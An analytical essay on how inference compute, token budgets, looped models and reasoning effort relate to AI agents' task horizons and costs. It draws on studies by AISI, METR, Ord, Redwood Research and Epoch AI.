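Other models get worse when they run too many loops. The abstract of *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often peaks at some number of loops and then collapses, and proposes a training method that steers the internal state towards a stable point. *Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting* (2026) reports this problem in the smaller version of Ouro, which has 1.4 billion parameters. When it runs more loops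 than it was trained with, it keeps restarting its written reasoning with words like "Wait" and "Hmm" until it reaches the token limit. With still more loops, the answers it does finish are more often wrong. A language model edited Ouro's parameters without retraining it, and the edited version kept its accuracy for one more loop.

An index that covers looped models would therefore need two loop counts, one for training and one for use. The Ouro result also suggests that the number of loops and the number of tokens can't always be chosen separately, since extra loops made the model generate more tokens without making it more accurate.

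### From effective parameters to task horizon

These papers report prediction loss and, in several cases, scores on benchmarks of short questions, but none measures task horizon. A forecaster can still roughly estimate it by combining the effective parameter counts from these experiments with the relation between size and horizon in the Llama models.

For the hypothetical model with 8 billion parameters and four loops, the three diminishing-returns formulas give an effective size of 10 to 19 billion parameters. Between Llama's 8-billion and 70-billion models, the estimated elasticity of horizon with respect to parameters is about 0.59. If the same elasticity applies here, looping would make the horizon 16% to 64% longer. If every repeated layer counted as a new one, the horizon would more than double.

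The first step of this estimate comes from measurements on small looped models, and the second from benchmark-based horizons of much larger models without loops. None of these studies tested whether the two can be combined. If long tasks depend more on reasoning than on recalling facts, the estimate is probably too low. A direct test would need looped models that can work as agents. Huginn, which solves about 40% of school mathematics problems, would probably fail most of the tasks METR uses to measure today's best models.

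## What longer reasoning and larger token budgets buy

Written reasoning, like looping, adds computation without adding parameters. Looped models are still mostly research systems, but every leading agent reasons in writing, so researchers can measure its effect on long tasks by changing the token budget. The gains range from almost nothing to a sevenfold increase in task horizon, depending on the tasks, the model and how the agent uses the extra tokens.

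### Three ways to use more tokens

On each turn, an agent reads its context, reasons in writing and takes an action, such as running a command or submitting an answer. A developer can let it reason longer before each action, let it take more actions in one run, or start several independent runs of the same task.

With longer reasoning, an agent repairing a program may notice that a planned edit would break something else. With more actions, it can make the edit, run the tests and respond to any failures. Independent runs can start from different guesses about the cause of the bug, but the agent can't use mistakes from one run to correct another, and a person or a program has to pick the run that worked.

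A token budget doesn't distinguish between these uses, and it includes the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) estimated how many tokens agents use on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, before they reach the usual turn limits. The estimate was about 473,000 tokens for a limit of 50 turns and about 16 million for 250. Five times as many turns take about 34 times as many tokens, probably because the agent's growing context counts as input again on every turn. Rereading earlier text takes much less arithmetic if the system has stored its results for that text, so total tokens can greatly overstate the number of operations in long runs.

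### How training makes long reasoning useful

A model trained only to predict text can write out its reasoning, but it has learned mostly from finished explanations, which rarely include failed attempts and corrections. If it makes an early mistake, the text that follows tends to build on it.

During reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same problem many times, and a program checks each final answer. The training algorithm makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. In one common version, it compares each attempt's score with the average for all attempts at that problem. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one a weight of −0.25.

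A model can learn to reason at length without being told to. If attempts that recheck a step succeed more often, training makes rechecking more common, and the reasoning gets longer because rechecking takes tokens. This may be why the Qwen3 models that Sinha and colleagues tested could ignore their own earlier errors when they reasoned in writing. But the reward applies to the whole attempt, so training can also reinforce useless passages that happen to appear in successful ones. This training works best where a program can check the result, as in mathematics and coding.

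When OpenAI introduced o1, its first model of this kind, in September 2024, it published two charts showing that accuracy on a mathematics competition rose with the compute used in training and with the compute used for reasoning. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out that both charts have a logarithmic horizontal axis, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute.

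### Runs that outlast the context window

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. McFadyen and colleagues used token budgets that ran into the millions, but the smallest window among the models they tested holds 200,000 tokens. Whenever an agent's context passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarized the earlier turns, and the agent continued with the summary in their place.

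Summarising also keeps attention compute roughly proportional to the length of the run. But the agent loses any detail the summary leaves out, unless it can find that detail again in its files.

### Budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens

In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study of six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. Each model attempted up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks, with ten runs per task.

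A model could use at most 16,000 reasoning tokens before each action, so a larger budget mainly meant more turns. An agent could submit up to 999 answers in a run. In half the runs, the system reported after each submission whether the answer was right, or gave a partial score on HealthBench, the medical benchmark; in the other half, it confirmed only that it had saved the answer. A run ended early if the agent gave at least three equivalent answers in a row.

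The table compares the top of the usual budget range with the study's budgets. Gains are in percentage points, averaged over the six models, and the last column shows the gain per doubling of the budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
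| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | less than 0.1 |

Per doubling of the token budget, the gain on TerminalBench is close to the gain on FrontierMath. It looks small only because the TerminalBench budget rose by little more than a third. AISI's July 2026 summary, *More compute, more capability*, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Most of that gain evidently comes before the budget reaches the top of the usual range. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, because the researchers used only 12 problems and report a margin of ±11 points.

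On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when agents learned whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when they didn't. Both groups had the same number of tokens, so an index based on compute would also have to specify how much feedback the agent receives.

The researchers counted a curve as flat if its slope at the largest budget was less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all six had levelled off on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones generally kept improving. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern. Most models were still improving at the largest budgets on the study's two cybersecurity benchmarks, which bring the total to seven benchmarks and 12 models.

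A curve can be flat because agents stopped before using the larger token budget. Without feedback, 92% to 100% of runs on each benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the agent kept repeating an answer, well before it had used all its tokens. On TerminalBench, about a third of the runs without feedback used the whole budget.

### What newer models gain from a large budget

To find out how newer models had improved, McFadyen and colleagues compared which tasks each model could solve in at least two of five runs. On those tasks, they also measured how often each model succeeded and how many output tokens it needed.

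Newer models could solve more tasks on all five main benchmarks, and the gains on FrontierMath and TerminalBench were concentrated on harder tasks. They were also more reliable on every benchmark except HealthBench. Newer models used fewer tokens on TerminalBench, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, but there was no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Harder tasks take more tokens, which could have hidden some reductions, but the overall pattern was the same on tasks that every model could solve.

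On FrontierMath, GPT-5 levelled off as token budgets grew, while later models were still solving new problems. This is evidence against an index that multiplies model quality by tokens. AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, so a measure of overall quality can describe the average trend but not performance on every task.

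### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also used their results to compare one run on the full budget with ten runs on a tenth of it each. The ten runs count as a success if any of them solves the task. The table gives average success rates at the largest budget and the approximate total budget at which ten runs begin to do better than one.

| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs | Ten runs do better from |
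|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million tokens |

On the two question-and-answer benchmarks, fresh attempts help even at small budgets because a short run can produce a complete answer. On the other three, an agent works with files or programs over many turns, so a run with a tenth of a small budget may be too short to succeed. The results also depend on someone being able to recognise the successful run, which is realistic for software with good tests but not for most medical advice.

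Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. This result comes from only 12 problems, so it is weak evidence about any one model, but the direction was the same on all five benchmarks.

### Reasoning effort against hours allowed

Every model in the AISI study could reason for up to 16,000 tokens before each action, so the results don't show whether extra turns would help an agent that reasons only briefly. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026), a benchmark the Analog Design Bench Team released in September, provides a small test of this. In each of its 50 tasks, which come from 17 chip designers, an agent has to design a circuit from transistors and other components, test it in a simulator and revise it until it meets every electrical requirement. A separate program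 grades the design, and the agent never sees the result.

The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at five reasoning-effort settings for up to six hours and scored the circuits it produced along the way.

| Reasoning effort | Gain between two and six hours |
|---|---|
| Max | 10 points (from 72% to 82%) |
| XHigh | 6 points |
| High | none |
| Medium | none |
| Low | none |

The four extra hours helped only the agents that reasoned most before each step. If thinking per step and time contributed separately, the extra hours would have added about the same number of points at every setting. Every low-effort run that was still unsuccessful at six hours had made its last change to the circuit within the first hour. An agent that thinks little may not notice that its circuit fails, or may not work out why, and then it can't make use of the remaining time. More thinking per step can also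 increase the number of useful steps an agent takes.

A token budget is the number of tokens an agent may use, and the low-effort agents evidently stopped using theirs. An index that counted the tokens used instead might fit the results better, but a forecaster would then have to predict when agents stop.

The evidence comes from one model with one attempt per task at each setting. A difference of ten points is five circuits, and a difference of six points is three. In a larger experiment, with three attempts per task, five models at high effort settings each gained 14 to 20 points between two and six hours. That is evidence that extra time helps at high effort, but the researchers didn't repeat the comparison at low effort.

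In another experiment, agents received a plan of a suitable circuit without the component sizes. At six hours, the plan raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate from 59.3% to 78.0%. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's by 10 points at two hours but by less than 1 point at six. Apparently the stronger model could work out a suitable plan if it had enough time, while the weaker one often could not. How far extra reasoning can replace missing knowledge seems to depend on what the model can already do.

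Token counts were also a poor guide to which models did best. Across 15 combinations of model, effort setting and agent software, those that wrote more tokens tended to have slightly lower pass rates. GLM-5.3 Flash wrote about 3.5 times as many tokens per attempt as Claude Fable 5 but passed 19% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Fable 5.

### Wasted and harmful reasoning

Small models can gain very little from extra steps. Lee and Choi (2026), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents*, tested four models with 7 to 30 billion parameters on OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer through its screen. Raising the limit from 15 steps to 100 brought little or no improvement for most of them, and the extra steps mostly prolonged runs that had already gone wrong. Fewer of the 30-billion-parameter model's runs ended at the step limit, but more ended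 with the agent wrongly declaring the task complete.

Seeing a few previous screenshots helped these agents much more. Average success rose from about 18% with only the current screenshot to over 25% with one previous screenshot and 28.6% with four, then fell to 27.2% with eight. Agents that saw only the current screenshot often repeated the same click because they couldn't tell whether it had worked.

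Extra work can also spoil a correct result. After 182 minutes of a six-hour run on the circuit benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol had a design that met every requirement. It kept editing, and the version it submitted at 265 minutes had 318 microvolts of output noise, above the limit of 300. McFadyen and colleagues saw the same problem on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, though, models kept the right answers they found.

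The curves in the AISI study can't show this kind of harm, because a run counts as a success from its first correct submission, whatever the agent submits later. On HealthBench, the best submission counts instead. When the researchers counted only the last answer from runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. For a user who receives only the final answer, the gains from a large budget would therefore be smaller than the curves suggest.

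Reasoning longer before a single answer has limits. McFadyen and colleagues chose the cap of 16,000 tokens because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks there. They also cite Gema and colleagues, who found that longer reasoning made results worse, and Sprague and colleagues, who found that chain of thought helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic problems. A larger total budget still added almost 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam, because agents could try again.

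Dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes can reveal waste. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that this cost per success first falls as the budget grows, because more runs have time to finish. It later rises, because the extra tokens go mostly to runs that will fail anyway. An evaluator looking for the limit of a model's ability would keep increasing the budget after the cost per success starts to rise, whereas a company paying for the work might stop there.

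### Task horizon at different budgets

METR publishes one horizon for each model and success rate, instead of a curve showing how the horizon changes with the token budget. In a 2025 discussion, *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, a METR staff member said that the 2-million-token limit on each run at the time was meant to be too high to matter, and that agents seemed to stop improving well before they reached it. The staff member warned that this might already be out of date.

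Later evidence on software tasks is mixed. AISI noted in March 2026 that METR's results suggest larger budgets may not keep helping on all such tasks. But on MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not. The same work would have taken a person weeks.

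AISI also looked at the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each of 211 METR tasks. This minimum rose with task length, from thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute to millions for one that takes an hour. A limit of 2 million tokens would therefore cut off long tasks first, and could lower a model's measured horizon without affecting short tasks.

That relation describes how much work different tasks need, not how much a given model's horizon grows with its budget. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates the two. A task twice as long should take about twice as many tokens, even for a model that can easily do both. Getting a model to succeed on tasks that are beyond it at its present budget should take more compute than that. For tasks that are easy to check, the essay's guess is that eight times the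 inference compute might double the horizon, an elasticity of one third.

AISI's horizon estimates, which come from cybersecurity tasks, are more favourable. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to 14. Twenty times the tokens gave seven times the horizon, so the elasticity is

ln(7) / ln(20) ≈ 0.65

and doubling the horizon would take about 2.9 times the tokens. Older models gained less, so the elasticity isn't the same for every model. The estimated growth of horizons over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

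The 0.65 figure may be too high even for these tasks. AISI estimated the effect of a smaller budget by taking longer runs and counting them as failures if they hadn't succeeded within that budget. An agent that knew from the start it had only 2.5 million tokens might have used them more efficiently.

### Log-linear and power-law returns

Researchers describe the returns to larger budgets in two ways. In a log-linear relation, each doubling of tokens adds the same number of percentage points to the success rate, as AISI reported in March 2026. In a power law, each doubling multiplies the task horizon by the same factor:

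success rate = a + b × log₂(T)

H = k × T^ε

Here T is the number of tokens, ε is the elasticity, and a, b and k are fitted constants. The first relation sounds much less favourable, but both can hold for the same model. Suppose the tasks in a benchmark are spread evenly over ten doublings of length, from 1 minute to about 17 hours. Each time a model's horizon doubles, about another tenth of the tasks come within reach, and the success rate rises by about 10 points. If ε is one third, each doubling of tokens lengthens the horizon by a third of a doubling and adds about 3.3 points. If ε is 0.65, it adds 6.5. In general,

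b ≈ ε / (number of doublings in task length that the benchmark covers)

The gain per doubling depends on the benchmark's mix of tasks as well as on the model, so gains of 3.5 points per doubling on FrontierMath and 1.9 on Humanity's Last Exam don't show that reasoning tokens help more in mathematics. The power law has a similar weakness, because an elasticity measured across the flat range that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's tasks would overstate the gain from further tokens.

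A straight line on a logarithmic axis is also weak evidence that a model reasons well. Forethought compares the o1 chart with results from an earlier study, *Large Language Monkeys*, which ran models up to thousands of times on each problem and took the best answer. Those results also looked nearly straight between about 20% and 80% success. To show that one model uses its tokens better than another, a developer has to test both over the same range of budgets. OpenAI didn't do this when it presented o3's results on a set of visual puzzles, where o3's highest setting used more than 1,000 times as much compute as o1's low setting.

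Both formulas fail when a model stops improving. The log-linear formula would eventually exceed 100%, and the power law has no upper limit. Every model levelled off on HealthBench, and the two oldest also levelled off on FrontierMath. A formula that covers these cases needs a ceiling for each model and type of task, just as the formulas for looped models need one on what repeated passes can add.

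## Whether rising horizons come from more compute per task

The best agents use far more tokens on a task than their predecessors did. Ord estimated in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) that over seven years, the number of parameters in leading models grew about 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they generated per task grew about 100,000-fold. Over the same period, the longest task horizons grew several thousand-fold, from two seconds for GPT-2 to a few hours. Tokens per task therefore grew by a factor at least ten times as large as task length did.

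Horizons may have risen because developers spent more on computation for each task, in which case the trend will slow when the cost gets too high. Alternatively, better models may have taken on longer tasks, which need more tokens for the same reason that they take people more hours. A single index should give tokens much more weight in the first case than in the second.

### Reading hourly cost off METR's curves

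Ord asked how much an agent costs for each hour of human work it does. This hourly cost is the cost of a task as long as the model's 50% horizon, divided by that horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon that spends $20 on a task that takes a human two hours costs $10 an hour, however long the agent runs.

METR's total spending on each model couldn't answer the question. METR keeps running a model until its results stop improving, and sometimes spends many times more than it needed to. Ord turned instead to a chart that METR had published with its evaluation of GPT-5, which shows how each model's horizon rises with the amount it may spend per task. Both axes are logarithmic. If C is the cost of a task and w the hourly cost, then

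log H = log C − log w

so every constant hourly cost is a straight line with a slope of 1, and cheaper rates lie further to the left.

For each model, Ord drew the cheapest such line that touches its curve, and called the point of contact the sweet spot. Doubling the spending more than doubles the horizon before that point and less than doubles it after. Ord also marked a saturation point, where 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%, but acknowledged that any such cutoff is somewhat arbitrary.

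A human software engineer costs about $120 an hour on this chart. The models' rates, in dollars per hour of human work, vary widely:

| Model | Lower rate | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | $40 at its sweet spot | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | $13 on 45-minute tasks | $120 on two-hour tasks |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 at its sweet spot | $13 where its final plateau begins |

GPT-5's spending limit rises from about $10 to $240 per task, or 25-fold, while its horizon rises 2.7-fold. The elasticity of horizon with respect to spending is therefore about 0.31, close to Redwood Research's guess of one third.

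Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, at both their sweet spots and their saturation points. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and concluded that part of METR's trend comes from unsustainable growth in inference spending. If so, practical uses of agents would increasingly lag behind the trend.

Ord acknowledged weaknesses in this evidence. The chart covers only a few models. METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from the price of o1, which may have made them look several times too expensive. Some models also submitted answers only when their budgets had almost run out, so their curves jump at the end. In February 2026, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord described the result more cautiously, as weak evidence of a noisy trend.

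A second METR chart, which uses tokens instead of dollars, shows the same correlation for more models. On this chart, o1 has a longer horizon than o3 and GPT-5 at small token budgets but a shorter one at large budgets, so a single number for model quality can't rank these models at every budget.

### Larger tasks or higher relative cost

A task's cost can rise because the task is larger or because the agent has become more expensive compared with a person:

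cost of a task = (agent's cost ÷ human cost) × human cost

Suppose people charge $100 an hour, and an agent with a one-hour horizon costs $3 to run on a one-hour task, or 3% as much as a person. Its successor has a ten-hour horizon. If the successor costs $30 to run on a ten-hour task, it still costs 3% as much as a person, and the extra tokens reflect only the size of the task. If it costs $300, that share rises to 30%, and some of the longer horizon may come from the heavier spending.

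Redwood Research reserves the term "inference scaling" for the second case. A rise in the cost ratio can't go on for long, because agents eventually cost more than people. Tasks can keep getting longer at the same ratio without reaching that limit. Redwood guesses that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with exceptions such as the methods used to get gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But the essay's curves are invented for illustration, so they can't settle the dispute with Ord.

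The elasticity of horizon with respect to tokens determines how long higher spending alone could sustain the trend. If the elasticity is one third, a model needs 1,000 times the tokens for a tenfold longer horizon. Human cost rises only tenfold, so the model's cost goes from 3% of human cost to 300%, and higher spending couldn't have produced even one year of the recent tenfold annual growth at a competitive price. If the elasticity is 0.65, as on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, a tenfold longer horizon takes only about 35 times the tokens, and the model's cost rises from 3% of human cost to about 10%. Higher spending could then have sustained the trend for a while, but the cost ratio should have risen noticeably.

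### The cost of METR's successful runs

In the comments on the Redwood essay subtitled *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, a reader proposed comparing how fast inference costs and horizons double. A 2026 analysis of METR's run data, also published on Redwood Research's blog, made a more detailed comparison. Its author credits Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt with the ideas that inspired it, so it isn't a fully independent second opinion.

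For each model, the analyst selected successful runs on tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as the model's 50% horizon. The analyst multiplied the tokens in each run by the model's price to get the agent's cost, and took the human cost from METR's data. Recent leading models typically cost about 3% as much as a person. This ratio did not trend upward as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

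The analyst then measured how fast horizons grow when spending is limited. The "affordable" horizon is the longest task that a model has at least a 50% chance of completing for less than a set fraction of the human cost. To estimate that chance, the analyst fitted one curve for the probability of success at each task length and another for the probability that a successful run stays under the limit, then multiplied the two probabilities. If a model completes 60% of tasks of some length and 90% of those successes stay under the limit, the chance is 54%. This is above the 50% threshold, so the affordable horizon is longer than that length.

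For models released since 2024, the affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months under limits from 1/4 to 1/32 of human cost, about as fast as with no limit. The tightest limit, roughly 3% of human cost, is close to the typical cost of a success. It excluded some models, but enough remained to fit the trend. Affordable horizons at 80% success doubled every 2.8 to 3.1 months.

This is good evidence that a rising cost ratio did not drive the recent trend. But the limit allows more spending on longer tasks. At $120 an hour, 1/32 of the human cost is $3.75 for a one-hour task and $37.50 for a ten-hour task. The result therefore doesn't show how fast horizons would have grown if every model had been limited to the same number of tokens.

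In AISI's cybersecurity tests, horizons grew even with the budget fixed at 2.5 million tokens, so larger budgets can't explain all of the growth. But growth was faster with a budget of 50 million tokens, so the effects of better models and more tokens can't simply be added together.

### Why Ord's hourly rates came out higher

The analyst objects mainly that Ord's method divides the cost of one set of tasks by the length of another. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, or roughly $1 per hour of human work. But on METR's cost curve, GPT-5's horizon reaches one to two hours only when the budget is more than $10 per task.

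A 50% horizon comes from a curve fitted to tasks of every length. Once GPT-5's budget passes $10, most of the further gain in its fitted horizon comes from successes on tasks of 4 to 16 hours, which cost more because they are longer. Ord's calculation in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours.

The analyst applied Ord's method to newer data and compared the results with the median cost of successful runs near each model's horizon. Ord's method gave figures 9 to 64 times higher. Because the overestimate varies so much between models, it could create an apparent trend in hourly cost or hide a real one.

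This is a strong objection to using Ord's hourly rates to estimate what users pay. But the cost curves are still useful for estimating how a model's horizon changes with its budget. A token budget is set before anyone knows which tasks the agent will complete, and spending that allows long runs to succeed lengthens the horizon. The median cost of a successful run can't show how much shorter the horizon would be if the agent had to stop sooner.

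Ord does not appear to have answered the analysis publicly, though its author thanks Ord for comments on earlier drafts. In later forum comments, Ord raises a different concern: reinforcement learning, and to a lesser degree longer reasoning, has improved only some abilities, mainly those with results a program can check. On that view, benchmark progress has become a worse guide to other abilities.

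### Problems with the cost ratio

The 3% figure rests on rough cost estimates. For most runs, METR's data include only the total tokens, so the analyst assumed that half were input and half output. The prices came from OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models and listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at twice Anthropic's own price. According to *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), most of an agent's tokens and costs come from accumulated context and stored text that it rereads. Developers usually charge less for rereading stored text, so the analyst may have overstated some costs. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), METR's David Rein also said that such storage makes the true costs harder to work out.

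Counting only successful runs pushes the figure the other way. At any given length, agents probably succeed more often on the cheaper tasks, and *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* reports that failed attempts cost more than successful ones. If an agent succeeds with probability p and tries again after each failure, the average cost of a completed task is

cost of a success + cost of a failure × (1 − p)/p

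At the 50% horizon, the second term is the cost of one failure. If a success costs 3% of what a person would cost and a failure costs three times as much as a success, the total is 12%, excluding the cost of checking the result. When the analyst included failures, the cost ratio rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but changed little for most other models.

METR also used different agent software, or scaffolds, for different models. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* describes one comparison in which the cost of the same software feature varied about 2.5-fold between scaffolds running the same model. In another, removing 38% of the tokens from the output of an agent's tools raised the cost by 7%, because the agent took extra turns to recover the missing information. Differences this large could obscure a modest trend, but they could hide a steep one only if they consistently favoured newer models.

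A more basic problem for an index of compute is that the ratio compares dollar costs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that each new generation of chips performs an operation more cheaply. If an agent's cost stays at 3% of a person's while operations get cheaper, the agent may still be using more operations per hour of human work.

The ratio may also be much higher outside METR's suite. In July 2026, METR (2026) tested agents on NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors needed very roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. METR spent more than $10,000 on agents and estimated that they did at least as well as a person with the same money only up to budgets of $0 to $3,000, depending on the model. Agents here spent as much as people would have. Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the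 cost of most runs, so a token count would miss most of it.

METR points out that a time horizon doesn't fully specify the budget used to reach it. This matters little if agents stop improving at a small fraction of human cost, but much more if they are still improving when they cost as much as people. Rein said in January 2026 that agents were still much cheaper than people, but expected very long tasks to become expensive.

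### The speed-up around reasoning models

Horizons began growing faster at about the time developers introduced reasoning models. To test whether the growth rate had really changed, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results and checked how well each predicted later ones.

The three measures that sped up were METR's horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to the rest gave the best predictions on these measures, and the line for reasoning models was higher and steeper. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the growth rate remains uncertain. All three measures rely heavily on programming or mathematics, where developers have concentrated their training.

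Longer reasoning probably explains part of the initial jump. Ord argues, in essays listed in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, that most of the recent gains in reasoning come from using more compute on each run. In one comparison of a base model with a reasoning model, reinforcement learning improved results somewhat at the same number of tokens. It also let the model use chains of thought about 30 times longer effectively, which brought a much larger gain.

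The continued faster growth is harder to explain this way. If each new model had needed much more reasoning per hour of human work, the cost ratio should have kept rising, unless falling prices offset the increase. In the cost analysis, o1-preview and o1, the first reasoning models, were unusually expensive at their 80% horizons, but later models were not. A one-time increase in tokens per hour of work, followed by growth mostly in proportion to task length, would fit both results, but the cost data are too rough to establish this.

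WeirdML, the set of machine-learning problems behind the measure that showed no speed-up, gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. These rules limit how much an agent can learn by trial and error, but not necessarily how long it can reason before each attempt. If longer reasoning alone had been enough, some speed-up should have appeared there too. Epoch AI suggests that none appeared because developers haven't trained models for this kind of test. Epoch AI also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

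*METR Time Horizons* dates the faster growth of the Epoch Capabilities Index to early 2024, months before OpenAI introduced o1. If that date is right, longer chains of thought can't have started the speed-up, though it is hard to date a change in a trend from a few model releases.

### Tokens as a result of the horizon

On a fixed set of problems, newer models often need fewer tokens. Epoch AI reports that o4-mini, at high reasoning effort, used about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025. GPT-5.2, at low effort, needed about 5 million in December. Token use fell almost ninefold, but the cost fell only about threefold because each token was more expensive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that reaching a given level of capability gets 5 to 10 times cheaper each year.

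Tokens per task are therefore rising at the frontier while they fall on many older problems. A 2026 study by Gundlach and colleagues, cited in a review of metrics by METR (2026), found the same pattern in cost. A fixed level of capability gets much cheaper over time, but frontier performance requires ever higher spending. Both trends would be expected if much of the growth in tokens comes from harder and longer tasks. Part of the growth comes from METR's check that each model had a large enough token budget, because passing that check takes more tokens as tasks get longer.

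Token use doesn't follow task length exactly. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared token use on 500 software tasks with experts' ratings of how long each would take a person. The rank correlation was 0.32, where 1 would mean tokens and ratings put the tasks in the same order. About 11% of the tasks rated at over an hour used fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes. But these tasks cover a fairly narrow range of lengths. Over the wider range in METR's suite, the minimum token counts AISI found rose much faster than human time.

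If longer tasks get larger token budgets, a comparison across models will overstate how much extra tokens extend the horizon. Suppose one model has a one-hour horizon and uses a million tokens on a one-hour task, while a better model has a ten-hour horizon and uses ten million on a ten-hour task. Both tokens and horizon differ by a factor of ten. But if the elasticity of horizon with respect to tokens is one third, giving the first model ten million tokens would extend its horizon to only about 2.2 hours. The rest of the difference comes from the second model being better.

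Two equations show how the causes fit together. Let m stand for everything about the model, including its training, and let τ be the number of tokens the agent may use per hour of human work:

H = m × T^ε

T = τ × H

The first equation describes what a larger budget does for a given model. The second describes a budget that grows with the length of the tasks. Substituting one into the other gives

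H = (m × τ^ε)^(1/(1 − ε))

This holds when ε is below 1, which on Ord's curves means beyond the sweet spot. If ε is one third, doubling m makes the horizon 2.8 times as long, because the better model takes on longer tasks and gets a larger budget for them. Doubling τ makes it only 1.4 times as long.

The equations also show why the two sides can disagree so much about how much of the growth comes from tokens. On the Redwood account, if τ has stayed constant, all the growth comes from the model, because only m changed. If we count total tokens instead, they account for a share ε of the growth on a logarithmic scale, or a third if ε is one third. The longer horizons required larger budgets, but those budgets would not have been enough without better models.

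An index could use either T or τ, but its formula for training compute has to match that choice. The Llama and Qwen comparison gave an elasticity of 0.454 with respect to effective compute. If that figure describes models with a fixed token budget, it rises to 0.454/(1 − ε) when budgets grow with task length. If ε is one third, the elasticity is 0.68, and horizons could grow tenfold a year with about 30-fold growth in effective compute, instead of the 160-fold that 0.454 requires. With AISI's ε of 0.65, sixfold growth would be enough.

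Much of the apparent mismatch between training compute and the recent trend could therefore come from treating the token budget as fixed. To test this, researchers would have to run the same models at several budgets on tasks of several lengths and estimate ε separately from the improvement between models.

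## Why sequential and parallel computation are not interchangeable

A count of operations is the same whether a model performs a thousand operations at once or one after another. But some tasks have to be done in sequence, because each step needs the result of the one before. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) gives Sudoku as an example. Solving many easy puzzles can take as many operations as solving one hard puzzle. Extra processors speed up the easy ones, where a solver can fill in many squares independently, but not the hard one, where each square depends on others. Liu and colleagues object that research on scaling usually reports parameters and operations as single numbers, which treats width (how many operations a model does at the same time) as interchangeable with depth (how many it does in sequence).

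### A thousand swaps

Suppose five cups of different colours stand in a row, and someone reads out 1,024 swaps, such as "first and fourth". A person who makes the swaps one at a time needs 1,024 steps to find the final order. A team can find it in ten rounds, because any two rearrangements of the cups combine into one. In the first round, 512 people each combine two neighbouring swaps. In the second, 256 people each combine two neighbouring results, and so on until a single rearrangement is left.

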